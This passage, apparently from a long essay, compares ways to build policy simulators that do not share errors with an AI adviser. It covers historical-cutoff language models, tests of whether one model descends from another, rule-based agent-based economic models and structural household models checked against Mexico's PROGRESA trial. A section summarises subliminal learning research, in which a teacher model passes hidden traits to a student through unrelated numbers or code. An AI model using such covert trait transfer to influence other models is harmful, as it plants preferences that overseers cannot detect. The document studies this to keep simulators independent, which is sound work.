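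Any dividing line restricts only the simulator's training text. A current adviser was probably trained on most of the web pages from 2013, so the 2013 version of DatedGPT would share most of its training text with the adviser, including the mistakes in it. An earlier cutoff reduces the overlap in relevant text, but it also leaves the simulator with less knowledge of anything like the policy. Talkie's training text, for instance, predates the mobile phone. To separate the two fully, the adviser's developer would have to keep some text out of the adviser's training and reserve it for the simulator, which none of these projects arranged.

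### From text to simulator

After choosing a split, the builder has to remove documents that appear on both sides of it. Kocur used MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and compares compact summaries of them. This removed 418 of 298,102 documents, which held 0.2 per cent of the text. That figure is a lower bound on the overlap, because the method would miss 23 per cent of pairs that share 80 per cent of their word runs, and it doesn't recognise a clean transcription and a badly scanned copy as the same book. When Kocur later checked 2,944 documents set aside for testing, 180 had at least half their content in the training text. A ministry can't compare the simulator's text with the adviser's at all unless the developer discloses what the adviser was trained on.

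The builder must also exclude text written by AI. An early cutoff date excludes most of it, because people were not yet publishing chatbot output in 2013. But old books have to be scanned, and Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription tends to insert invented modern facts into the text. Conventional transcription avoids this but makes many errors. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional transcriptions performed only 30 per cent as well as one trained on human transcriptions, or 70 per cent as well after simple cleaning. AI can also influence a collection without writing any of it. Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books as earlier or later than 1840. Liu used only the labels, but if Claude were the adviser, its errors would have helped determine which books the simulator was trained on.

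Training should then start from fresh weights, because further training doesn't reliably remove what a model has already learned. Fittschen, Li and colleagues, in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, found that models trained from scratch kept historical periods separate better than existing models fine-tuned on the same kind of text. The expert models in *Branch-Train-Merge* don't meet this requirement, because they all began as copies of one seed model trained on a mixture of domains, even though they share no parameters once separated. Some builders also make a new *tokenizer*, the component that cuts text into pieces, so that the vocabulary isn't modern either. Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, did this for a small model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995.

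Computing costs need not prevent the training of small models on separate text. Liu's training run took 21 hours on a single processor, and Kocur reports a cost of about $104. Text is scarcer than computing power. To train a sister model of ChronoGPT, He and colleagues went through their pre-2000 collection more than 70 times.

A freshly trained model can only continue text. Before it can play a parent deciding about school, it needs examples of instructions and good responses, and most builders reintroduce modern AI at this stage. For ChronoGPT, He and colleagues gathered over 425,000 examples, of which some 67,000 came from GPT-3, and used GPT-4.1 to screen out anything that depended on knowledge from after 1999. Because both of those models come from OpenAI, the resulting simulator is not fully independent of any OpenAI adviser.

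Yan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro turn each year's documents into questions and answers, and used a script to reject any pair containing content absent from the source document. Luo and colleagues similarly restricted answers to words from a historical passage and a short list of function words. Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions to fit those answers, and the team then trained its own 1913 model to write many more. Such rules keep out modern facts and vocabulary, but they are less effective against a modern model's preferences, which can still influence which passages become examples and which questions go with them.

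Talkie's first training examples came from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 conversed with it. After this training, an earlier version spoke in listicles. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own historical models as graders instead.

A ministry can at least avoid simulators built with help from its adviser's model family. Talkie would be a poor check on a Claude adviser, and DatedGPT would be a poor check on a DeepSeek one. Even this precaution doesn't guarantee separation, because Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs.

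### Knowledge that leaks past the cutoff

A stated cutoff can be badly wrong. In a first attempt, Liu dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu's training text had very little from the two centuries before 1840 but contained twentieth-century material. Given the list of Chinese reign names up to 1840, the model added the next one. Liu re-dated the books and deleted suspect paragraphs, then checked for later text using signs that the cleaning rules hadn't used. At least four of the remaining books appeared to date from after 1840, and a medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

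Later text often enters historical training data because catalogue dates are wrong. TypewriterLM correctly answered questions about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals and other series that the library had dated by their first year. Kocur found 13 modern scans in the Polish collection, and the date field had flagged none of them. Talkie can give details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, despite a filter designed to remove anachronistic documents.

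The obvious test for leaks is to ask the model about events after its cutoff. Across all its yearly versions, ChronoGPT completed lists of US presidents correctly in 67 of 83 cases before the cutoff and in none after it. The failures after the cutoff are reassuring because the model clearly could do the task. A similar result means less for TypewriterLM, whose best version identified and dated only 6.2 per cent of events before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent of later ones. A model that recalls so little would show few leaks even if its training text had many.

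Liu also measured how low a probability the model assigned to each character in a history compiled after the cutoff, compared with a modern model. By this measure, events after 1840 were 38 per cent more surprising than events up to 1820, whereas modern models showed almost no difference. As expected, adding later court records to a smaller model's training text reduced the effect. Yet none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the later material that the search of the books had found. A model can therefore pass such tests even when its training text contains material from after the cutoff.

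These tests also look for facts with dates, but beliefs about how people behave matter more in a policy check. The belief that parents respond strongly to money, for example, has no date. A simulator could absorb it from a modern editor's preface or an AI grader and still never name a later president. Luo and colleagues have a similar worry about modern social values, which they consider hard to detect.

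### Testing a claim of separate origin

A ministry that buys a simulator may want to check that it was not derived from the adviser. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by comparing the two models' weights. A language model has many thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections would not change the model's behavior. If two models began from separate random weights, there is no reason to expect a unit in one to resemble the unit in the same position in the other. The test pairs the most similar units across the two models and calculates the probability that so many pairs would fall in matching positions by chance.

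Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 open models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 pairs that shared a starting point, even where developers had trained one of the models on another 750 billion tokens. A second version works across different architectures but doesn't give exact probabilities. Both versions test only whether the models' starting weights were separate. Two models that started from different random weights count as independent even if they learned from identical text or one learned from the other's outputs. Both versions also require access to both models' weights, which developers of leading advisers usually keep private.

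*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether one language model was derived from another without needing the suspected derivative's weights. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. If a simulator assigns higher probability to the adviser's late training examples than to its early ones, it was probably derived from the adviser. The test detected this pattern very clearly in all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. It requires the adviser's training examples in their original order, so in practice the adviser's developer would have to run it or publish the data. It also doesn't detect shared text, and two models trained on nearly the same collection in different orders passed as independent.

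Comparing what models say is simpler, but similar answers don't prove that one model descends from another. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) collected one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and could identify which of 94 models had produced a set of 40 answers 92.5 per cent of the time. Palmyra X5, sold by the company Writer, and Qwen3 235B each answered most like the other, but Parikh does not treat this as proof that one came from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its actual derivative.

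Parikh's method is more useful for checking whether a rented simulator is the model the seller claims. Of 96 services tested, 92 matched their label, but one sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4. A ministry that skipped this check could unknowingly rent its adviser's model under another name. None of these tests shows whether the simulator's errors differ from the adviser's.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

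Research on *subliminal learning* gives builders a reason to be cautious about training a simulator on data the adviser generates, even data that has nothing to do with policy, such as lists of numbers. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

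Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments the effect was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. A student model that had learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned them in up to 50 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in about 13 per cent when the researchers removed the instructions.

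Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found across five open models that students also picked up traits related to the teacher's. A teacher that favoured emerald could make its student favour green, and in three-quarters of their comparisons some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A test for only the original trait could therefore miss a real change in the student. Computer code and solutions to maths problems carried traits as well as numbers did.

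These findings don't refute Nief and colleagues, because Zhao and Zhong used LoRA throughout. But Nief and colleagues can't explain the original results with OpenAI's models, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, the teacher and student also started from the same weights. A simulator that starts from fresh weights and trains all of them would avoid both LoRA and shared starting weights. The riskiest design is probably one that uses LoRA to adapt the adviser's own base model to survey data the adviser wrote. None of these experiments tested whether a mistaken belief about how parents respond to money can spread this way.

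### Whether clean models are good enough

The main objection to this approach is that a model with carefully controlled training data may be too weak to simulate anyone. On a standard test of instruction-following, a judge preferred ChronoGPT's answers to those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat only 13 to 17 per cent of the time. Qwen is a similar size but was trained on about 31 times as many tokens. DatedGPT did about as well overall as other small models, but that is a low standard. Its 2024 version scored 23.7 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

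Larger historical models perform better than smaller ones but still far worse than modern models. On a test of everyday common sense, talkie scored 49.8 per cent, about the same as GPT-2 XL from 2019, and TypewriterLM scored 36.1. The modern Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than either, scored 65.9. Modern models can outperform historical ones even on knowledge of the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent earlier periods, talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

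Part of this gap comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday scenarios in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computing but trained on web text. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. These results suggest that restricted text harms general language ability less than knowledge, though the loss of knowledge is still serious for a simulator of modern parents.

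The best reply to the objection is that a simulator doesn't need to be a good general assistant. It only has to predict one kind of outcome well enough to be informative, and small models can do this on some tasks. Yan and colleagues used 61,290 news headlines to predict the next day's share prices, each time using a version of DatedGPT whose training text ended before the year being tested. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the model's rating of the news was associated with a 0.283 per cent higher return. The figure was 0.295 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a larger model that may already have read about the outcomes. Excluding later text from training doesn't guarantee useful predictions, however, since the figure for ChronoGPT was only 0.058 per cent in the same comparison.

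Calibration can also help. As He and colleagues point out, a statistical model fitted on top of a language model can compensate for the language model's poorer comprehension, much as mobility records did for the simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates. Kakhbod and Li recommend large models for summarising or classifying text, but see an advantage in using small, clean ones to forecast outcomes that the text doesn't state, such as the effects of a policy.

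However, judging whether a headline is good news is much easier than predicting how a poor household would respond to a new subsidy. The evaluations of these models cover benchmarks, historical events and share prices, but not responses to policy. GPT-4o missed real vaccination rates by wide margins when it impersonated trial participants without pilot data. A model of 1.3 billion parameters is far less capable and is unlikely to do better without such data. For now, a ministry could reasonably use one of these smaller models for narrow predictions, such as whether enrolment will rise or fall, after calibrating it on local records that the adviser hasn't seen.

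More text would allow larger models. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model could probably follow a detailed description of a policy, but its information about parents would still come only from text written before 1931.

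## The case for rule-based agent-based models

A simulator can also do without training text. The builder of an agent-based model writes its rules as equations and takes their numbers from records such as censuses, surveys and company accounts. If the ministry's simulator predicts that families will spend most of a school subsidy, it has a line that sets the share they spend, which a language model does not. An official can find that line, ask where the number came from, and change it.

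Many economic models solve for prices at which supply equals demand. Agent-based models drop this requirement and calculate each quarter from the one before, so some goods may go unsold and some workers may stay unemployed. In *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024) argue that dropping the requirement makes room for rules of thumb and sudden crises, but accept that it also made earlier models look arbitrary. Builders often gave agents random starting values and were satisfied if the simulated economy had booms and recessions of roughly the right kind, which almost any model can produce with enough free parameters.

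Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona therefore call a model *data-driven* only if it meets at least one of two conditions. Either real data supply some characteristic of every agent, such as each household's income, or the model follows a real series through time, such as a country's quarterly GDP. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of Austria that meets both conditions, and most of the recent work starts from that model.

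### A model with one agent per Austrian

The model has an agent for every person in Austria. At the end of 2010, that was 4,729,215 economically active people and 4,130,385 inactive ones, such as children and pensioners. It also has firms in 62 industries, a government, a central bank and a single commercial bank. The census supplies the number of inactive people, and business statistics supply the number of firms. Tables of what each industry buys from the others determine the materials a firm needs, and government accounts give average tax rates. A few numbers are rough assumptions. For example, the number of foreign buyers is set at half the number of Austrian firms.

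A firm plans its output from the demand for its product in the previous quarter and the growth it expects:

planned output = last quarter's demand × (1 + expected growth).

A firm that has demand for 1,000 units and expects growth of 0.5 per cent plans to make 1,005. It makes fewer if it lacks the workers, materials or machinery. It sets its price using expected inflation, likely costs and profit margin.

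Households spend a fixed share of the income they expect:

C = ψYᵉ / (1 + τ),

where C is the budget for goods before value-added tax, Yᵉ is expected income after income tax and social contributions, τ is the rate of value-added tax and ψ is the spending share. For 2010, ψ is 0.9394 and τ is 0.1529, so a household that expects €10,000 in a quarter plans to buy goods worth €8,148 before tax. It puts a further 7.36 per cent of its income into housing. Anyone who adds the two shares will notice that households plan to spend about 101 per cent of what they expect to receive. It is easy to find such an oddity in a written model and ask about it.

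All firms and households use the same forecasts of growth and inflation. They predict each from its own previous value, with a method called a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). For total output Y,

log Yᵉ(t) = α log Y(t − 1) + β + ε,

where ε is a random disturbance. The agents re-estimate α and β every quarter, so their forecasts adapt as the economy changes.

Each simulated quarter begins with these forecasts. The program then draws random shocks to exports, imports, government spending and the wider euro area. Firms look for loans and workers, produce their goods, and sell them to customers, who visit firms at random but are more likely to visit cheaper and larger ones. Finally, the program updates everyone's accounts, and a firm whose debts exceed its assets goes bankrupt. Its workers lose their income and its suppliers lose a customer, which can push other firms into trouble in later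 quarters. Poledna and colleagues run the 12-quarter simulation 500 times, with different random draws each time, and average the results.

### Forecasts compared with other models

Poledna and colleagues started the model in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and compared its forecasts with those of several other models. One was a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series from their own and one another's past values. Another was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a type that central banks commonly use, in which households and firms plan optimally for the future. The table gives the percentage by which one model's error in forecasting GDP was smaller than another's. A negative number means the first model's error was larger.

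| Quarters ahead | Agent-based model against VAR | Agent-based model against AR(1) | DSGE model against AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | −1.8 | −5.7 |
| 4 | 25.6 | −5.5 | −8.2 |
| 8 | 46.0 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| 12 | 49.2 | −2.7 | 3.7 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The large gains over the VAR mostly reflect a weak benchmark, since a simple autoregression forecast GDP about as well as the agent-based model at every horizon. Results for single industries varied more. At the three-year horizon, the agent-based model's error for real estate was 3.7 times the VAR's, which Poledna and colleagues link to the way national accounts estimate rents.

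The forecasts also relied partly on data that was not available at the time. They used revised statistics and Austria's tables of trade between industries, which appear four to five years late. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona point to a stricter test, a related model of Britain in the pandemic. Its builders forecast the recession of spring 2020 before the official figures came out, and were more accurate than most public and private institutions.

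Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, rebuilt the Austrian model independently and adapted it to Italy. Its forecasts were again comparable with those of basic statistical models. Accuracy stayed the same when they varied the number of agents, from one for every 100,000 real people and firms up to one for each in Austria. They explain that the number doesn't matter because the agents are too alike, sharing one forecast and much the same parameters. They judge that detailed data "contribute only marginally to the results". This weakens the case for using such a model as a policy check, because if a model with millions of households forecasts GDP no better than one with a handful, a good GDP forecast is little evidence that the household rules are right.

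The advantage may be larger in crises, when optimal planning and smooth adjustment are least realistic. *Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) reports that a version for the euro area outperforms benchmark models and predicts the onset of the 2008 recession without any outside shock.

### Calibration

Some behaviour leaves few records. Company accounts show how many people a firm employs, but not how far it lowers its targets when it is short of workers. Modellers estimate the parameters for such behaviour by *calibration*. They choose a value, run the model, compare the simulated economy with the real one, and adjust the value until the two are close.

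Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona break calibration into four decisions: which parameter values to try, which statistics to compare, how to combine the differences into one score, and whether to keep only the best values or a range of them. They consider the choice of statistics crucial and often overlooked. In a labour market model, for instance, comparing only unemployment and wages may reveal little about how hard people look for jobs. They found no calibration method that is clearly best, and one comparison across 41 models had no overall winner.

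*Approximate Bayesian inference* keeps a range of parameter values. The modeller starts with every value considered plausible, draws one at random and simulates an economy with it. After many repetitions, the values that produced economies resembling the real one count as more probable. The method is approximate because the model is too complicated for anyone to calculate the exact probability that it would produce the observed data. Newer versions train a neural network on the simulated pairs of parameters and economies, then use it to estimate the probable parameters from the real data. The network learns only from the simulations and is not a language model.

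An Oxford group that includes the economist J. Doyne Farmer used this approach in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024). They extended the Austrian model with a housing market and more varied households, and calibrated seven parameters. One sets how much a labour shortage affects a firm's production plans, where 0 means the firm ignores the shortage and 1 means it plans only what its workers can make. The estimate for Austria was 0.53, so a firm that expects demand for 1,000 units but has workers for only 900 would aim for 947.

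The new model was tested on 38 OECD countries, with forecasts starting from 20 dates between 2013 and 2017. Its median error for GDP was 41 per cent lower than that of a simple autoregression one quarter ahead and 62 per cent lower three years ahead. The original Austrian model, run on the same countries, was 3 to 12 per cent worse than the autoregression. The new model beat it in 33 of the 38 countries. A second comparison, which penalises extra parameters, favoured the new model in about 65 per cent of cases.

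These gains may not carry over to every model of this type. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) presents free software for building variants of the Austrian model and tests one across many EU countries, without Wiese and colleagues' calibration. A year ahead, this variant forecast investment better than an autoregression in several countries, but the autoregression often forecast GDP and inflation better.

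Calibration also leaves the parameters uncertain, because many sets of values fit about equally well. Wiese and colleagues estimated the influence of machinery shortages in Austria at 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Before they used any data, when every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the standard deviation was 0.29. They therefore draw values from the whole range when they forecast. A ministry could do the same for a policy, and would have more reason to trust a prediction that held for nearly all the draws. But the draws vary only the parameters, and the rules themselves could be wrong.

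### Measured and inferred behaviour

Modellers can measure the share of income that households spend in a survey of family budgets, or they can infer it by finding the share that makes simulated GDP match real GDP. Measuring it makes the simulator more independent of an AI adviser, because an inferred share depends on everything else in the model. Suppose a model leaves out consumer credit, and its builders fit it to years in which families borrowed heavily. The fitting will raise the share to compensate for the missing loans. An adviser trained on commentary about the same boom may also overestimate how much of their income families spend, and the two would then err in the same direction. If the share comes from a budget survey, leaving out credit still harms the forecast but doesn't distort the share.

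Poledna and colleagues calculated the Austrian model's ψ, the fraction of income that households spend, from national totals for consumption and income, and gave every household the same value. They did not use the inference method described above or observations of individual households. Wiese and colleagues used the European Central Bank's household survey data, and the households in their model spend different fractions of their income.

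Many models combine measurement and inference. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a pandemic model of half a million New Yorkers that took people's movements and contacts from mobile-phone data. The model then needed only one parameter for how much fear of infection reduced those contacts. Using records in this way is Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona's main answer to the complaint that agent-based models rest on arbitrary assumptions.

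Measured data also contain errors. In the New York model, the survey of household spending was largely inconsistent with the national accounts, partly because it omitted the rent that statisticians assign to homeowners. The builders had to make assumptions to reconcile the two. Reconciling data in this way can take more code than the model itself, and errors in that code are harder to spot than errors in a behavioural rule.

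Calibration can also drop a rule that is based on evidence about how firms behave. According to the Bank of Canada's summary of *CANVAS*, its version of the Austrian model, laboratory and survey evidence informed the model's pricing rule, in which a firm's price responds to its own costs and the demand for its own product. Wiese and colleagues included both responses as options, and their calibration switched them off in all 38 countries. The calibration rewarded accurate forecasts of national totals, in which differences between firms may largely cancel out, so the result doesn't show that real firms ignore their costs. A ministry studying a tax that raises costs in only a few industries would do better to keep the measured rule, even if it doesn't improve GDP forecasts.

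### One spending rule and a new subsidy

Suppose the school subsidy pays €300 a quarter to each of 100,000 families, or €30 million. In a survey, families like these spend 90 per cent of their income, so the builder sets ψ to 0.9. With value-added tax at 20 per cent, families spend €27 million of the subsidy in the first quarter, of which shops keep €22.5 million. Firms plan from last quarter's demand, so they raise output and hire more workers in the second quarter. If 40 per cent of what firms receive becomes household income after tax, households gain another €9 million and spend 90 per cent of that. Each round of extra sales is 0.3 times the one before (0.4 × 0.9/1.2), so sales eventually settle about €32 million a quarter above their old level (22.5/(1 − 0.3)).

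The weak step is using ψ for new money. The survey measured the share of total income that families spend, but the subsidy's effect depends on the share of each additional euro they spend. A family that spends €1,800 of its €2,000 monthly income might follow the rule "spend 90 per cent" or the rule "spend €600 on necessities plus 60 per cent of income". Both rules fit the survey average exactly. Under the second, the first round is €15 million, each later round is 0.2 times the one before, and extra sales settle at about €19 million. The model would then have overstated the effect by about 70 per cent, and forecasts made before the subsidy existed might not have revealed the error.

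Poledna and colleagues use their ψ in the same way, as the share of any additional income that households spend, although they derive it from total consumption. A survey that followed the same families before and after a change in income could distinguish between the two rules, and a randomized trial could do so more reliably. The ministry would also need to add a rule for enrolment, since none of these models includes a parent's decision about school. It could base that rule on records of which families enrolled their children at different levels of income and fees.

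### Behaviour that changes with the policy

The spending share may also change because of the subsidy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments then used, arguing that people adjust to policy, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Families who expect to receive the subsidy for ten years will probably spend more of it than families who expect the next government to cancel it. In the Austrian model, both would spend 94 per cent. Announcing the subsidy a year early would also have no effect in the model, because the agents base their expectations only on past output and inflation.

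Modellers reply partly that their agents learn. The agents in the Austrian model re-estimate their forecasts every quarter, and Poledna and colleagues argue that over time these forecasts become the best that such a simple rule allows. This answers the objection for expected growth and inflation, after a delay, but the spending share stays fixed throughout a simulation. In Meligrana and colleagues' software, a user can raise the share by 2 per cent for four quarters and see what happens to GDP. The user still has to decide whether a policy would change the share, and by how much.

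Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona recommend reproducing a real episode under the policies in force at the time, then changing one of them. Their example is a model of the Washington, D.C., housing market that tracked the boom and crash from 1997 to 2009. In the simulations, higher interest rates did little to stop the bubble, while stricter limits on how much people could borrow against a home worked much better. Matching the episode makes this result more credible than one from an invented city. But Washington never had the stricter limits, so the match doesn't test how buyers would have responded to them.

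They also want modellers to test whether each behavioural assumption improves forecasts, and to drop those that don't. This would make models simpler, but it could remove rules that a new policy depends on, such as the rule that firms respond to their own costs.

The main alternative is to assume that people choose whatever serves their goals best, so that their behaviour changes when the policy does. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona concede that this approach works for almost any decision, and that nobody has an equally general theory of rules of thumb. But they argue that it only moves the arbitrary choices from rules to goals, because someone still has to decide what the simulated people want.

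### Central banks and ministries

The Bank of Canada already uses this kind of model alongside its traditional ones. *CANVAS* (Hommes, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the bank's model as one of the first macroeconomic agent-based models to support a central bank's projections and alternative scenarios. Its forecasts were competitive with those of a VAR and a DSGE model. *Understanding Post-Pandemic Inflation Dynamics with a Behavioral Macroeconomic Model* (Grazzini, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) used the bank's model to study Canadian inflation after the pandemic. Several other central banks have adopted or extended the Washington housing model, and Meligrana's team includes researchers at the Bank of Italy and the Bank of England.

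The British government recently used an agent-based model in deciding the country's emissions limit for 2038 to 2042. Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget*, describe how they adapted the Oxford model to estimate the limit's economic effects. The Agile Initiative's *How can we assess the macroeconomic and inequality impacts of Carbon Budgets?* reports that preliminary results suggested the limit could support growth, with little effect on inflation or unemployment. The government's impact assessment cited the team's briefing three times, although the team was still validating the British household data.

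Youngman and colleagues name the lack of a bond market as a weakness, since government borrowing in the model doesn't become more expensive as debt rises. A more important limit for independence is that the first analysis took its figures for green investment and technical progress from the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, and assumed they were correct. If the committee underestimates the cost of heat pumps, the simulation will too, and so will an AI adviser that learned from the committee's reports.

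## The case for mechanistic economic models

Households in the agent-based model of Austria spend a fixed share of their expected income whatever the government does. The builder of a mechanistic economic model instead specifies what a family can afford and what it values, then calculates the choice it would make. A subsidy changes what the family can afford, so the model produces a new choice without anyone rewriting the family's behaviour. This is the usual answer to the Lucas critique, though it assumes that the family's values stay the same when the policy changes.

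### What the models hold fixed

A *tax-and-benefit microsimulation* calculates each household's income before and after a reform, assuming that nobody changes their behaviour in response. Its builders take a survey of real households and write the tax and benefit rules as computer code. EUROMOD, which covers the countries of the European Union, is a well-known example. Suppose the ministry surveys 100 poor families, of whom 70 already send their child to school. A subsidy of €40 a month for attendance would cost €2,800 a month, and the microsimulation would show which families gain. It would show no rise in enrolment, because it holds behaviour fixed. The ministry could use it to check an adviser's claims about who benefits, but not a forecast that enrolment will rise by 8 percentage points.

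A *structural model of household choice* accounts for how families respond to a policy. It holds their preferences fixed, and usually wages and prices too. If it predicts that five more of the 100 families will enrol a child, the cost rises to €3,000.

A *macroeconomic equilibrium model* holds preferences and production methods fixed but lets wages and prices adjust until supply equals demand. When children leave work for school, employers may have to pay the remaining child workers more, which gives some families a reason to keep a child at work. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, estimated that a Mexican school subsidy raised boys' wages by about 6 per cent in this way.

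The GDP forecasting record of DSGE models, the equilibrium models that central banks use, is a poor guide to how well they predict the effect of a policy. Randomized trials are a better test, but they seldom cover a whole economy, so the strongest evidence concerns models of households.

### A subsidy that no family has received

Suppose a family has an income of €500 a month and a child who could earn €100. The family has €600 if the child works and €500 if the child attends school. A €40 subsidy for attendance would raise the €500 to €540. Now suppose a second family receives no subsidy and has an income of €540 and a child who could earn €60. It also has €600 if the child works and €540 if the child attends school. If the two families have the same preferences, they will make the same choice.

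Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, show that this holds for any income y, child wage w and subsidy τ. Let s be 1 if the child attends school and 0 if the child works. With the subsidy, the family can spend

c = y + w(1 − s) + τs = (y + τ) + (w − τ)(1 − s).

The right-hand side is the budget of an unsubsidised family with income y + τ and child wage w − τ. The ministry can therefore predict the subsidy's effect by comparing families that already exist. If 60 per cent of families with income near €500 and a child wage near €100 send their child to school, and 68 per cent of those with income near €540 and a child wage near €60 do, the predicted effect is 8 percentage points. Repeating the comparison for every family and averaging the results gives the predicted effect for the whole population.

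The strongest argument for using a mechanistic model to check an AI adviser is that its prediction needs only data on incomes, wages and attendance, which the ministry can collect itself. It doesn't need a language model, data from an earlier subsidy or even a formula for what families value. The theory fits on one line, which any official can check.

The method assumes that the families being compared are otherwise alike. If remote villages have low wages and are also far from a secondary school, the distance will lower attendance there, and the comparison will understate the effect of the subsidy. The method also needs enough families with the right combinations of income and wage, and these are harder to find as the proposed subsidy gets larger.

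It fails if children have a third option, such as staying at home to look after younger siblings. If the child stays at home, the family with €500 has only that to spend, while the family standing in for it has €540, so the two no longer face the same choice. Such cases are common. In the Mexican survey described below, 44 per cent of 15-year-old girls neither attended school nor worked for pay. When there is a third option, the modeller has to assume a formula for the family's preferences and estimate its parameters, and a wrong formula can distort the prediction.

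### The trial in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. Payments started at 70 pesos a month in the third grade and rose to 255 pesos for girls and 225 for boys in the ninth. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to start early and 186 to wait about two years. Economists could therefore build a model using only data from families without the subsidy and compare its predictions with the measured effect.

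*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), a review of work that combines structural models with trials, describes a test of this kind that David Wise ran in 1985. The organisers of a housing experiment had offered a rent subsidy to randomly chosen low-income families. Wise estimated a model of housing demand from the families without the offer, used it to forecast the subsidy's effect on the others, and compared the forecast with the trial's result. Because random assignment had made the two groups alike, a bad forecast could only mean that the model was wrong. As far as Todd and Wolpin know, nobody repeated the exercise with a randomized trial until they did so in Mexico.

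For their simpler test, Todd and Wolpin applied the comparison of incomes and wages described above to 829 children aged 12 to 15 in the villages without the subsidy, taking the lowest wage paid to local day labourers as each child's potential wage. They predicted that the subsidy would raise girls' enrolment by 8.9 percentage points, and the actual rise in the trial was 11.3. For boys they predicted 2.1 points and the trial showed 2.8, but this close match came from two errors that cancelled out. Their prediction was too low for boys of 12 and 13 (0 against 4.9) and too high for boys of 14 and 15 (5.7 against 1.6). At the actual subsidy, 10 per cent of the girls had no comparable families in the data. This rose to 38 per cent for a subsidy 50 per cent larger.

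The more ambitious test allowed for children who stay at home. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) assumed that each couple decides every year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will attend school, stay at home or, from age 12, do paid work. Couples value consumption, children, schooling and having children at home, and they consider how today's choice affects later ones. School was free, so the data contained no differences in its price. Todd and Wolpin instead used differences in what children could earn, since a child who attends school gives up a wage.

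Todd and Wolpin estimated the couples' preferences by finding the values that made the choices in the survey most probable. They used data on 1,362 landless households in the control villages and 1,949 in the other villages, but for the other villages they used only data from before payments began. They then added the subsidy to the family's budget and calculated the new choices. The table shows attendance in percent and effects in percentage points for children aged 12 to 15.

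| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, measured | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| Effect of the subsidy, measured | 7.9 to 11.5 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Effect of the subsidy, predicted | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.7 to 10.8 |

The measured effect is a range because Todd and Wolpin calculated it in three ways: by comparing villages, by comparing years, and by combining the two. They calculated the predicted effect by predicting what attendance would be with the subsidy for a group of children who didn't have it, then subtracting the group's actual attendance. The predicted effect varies with the group they used.

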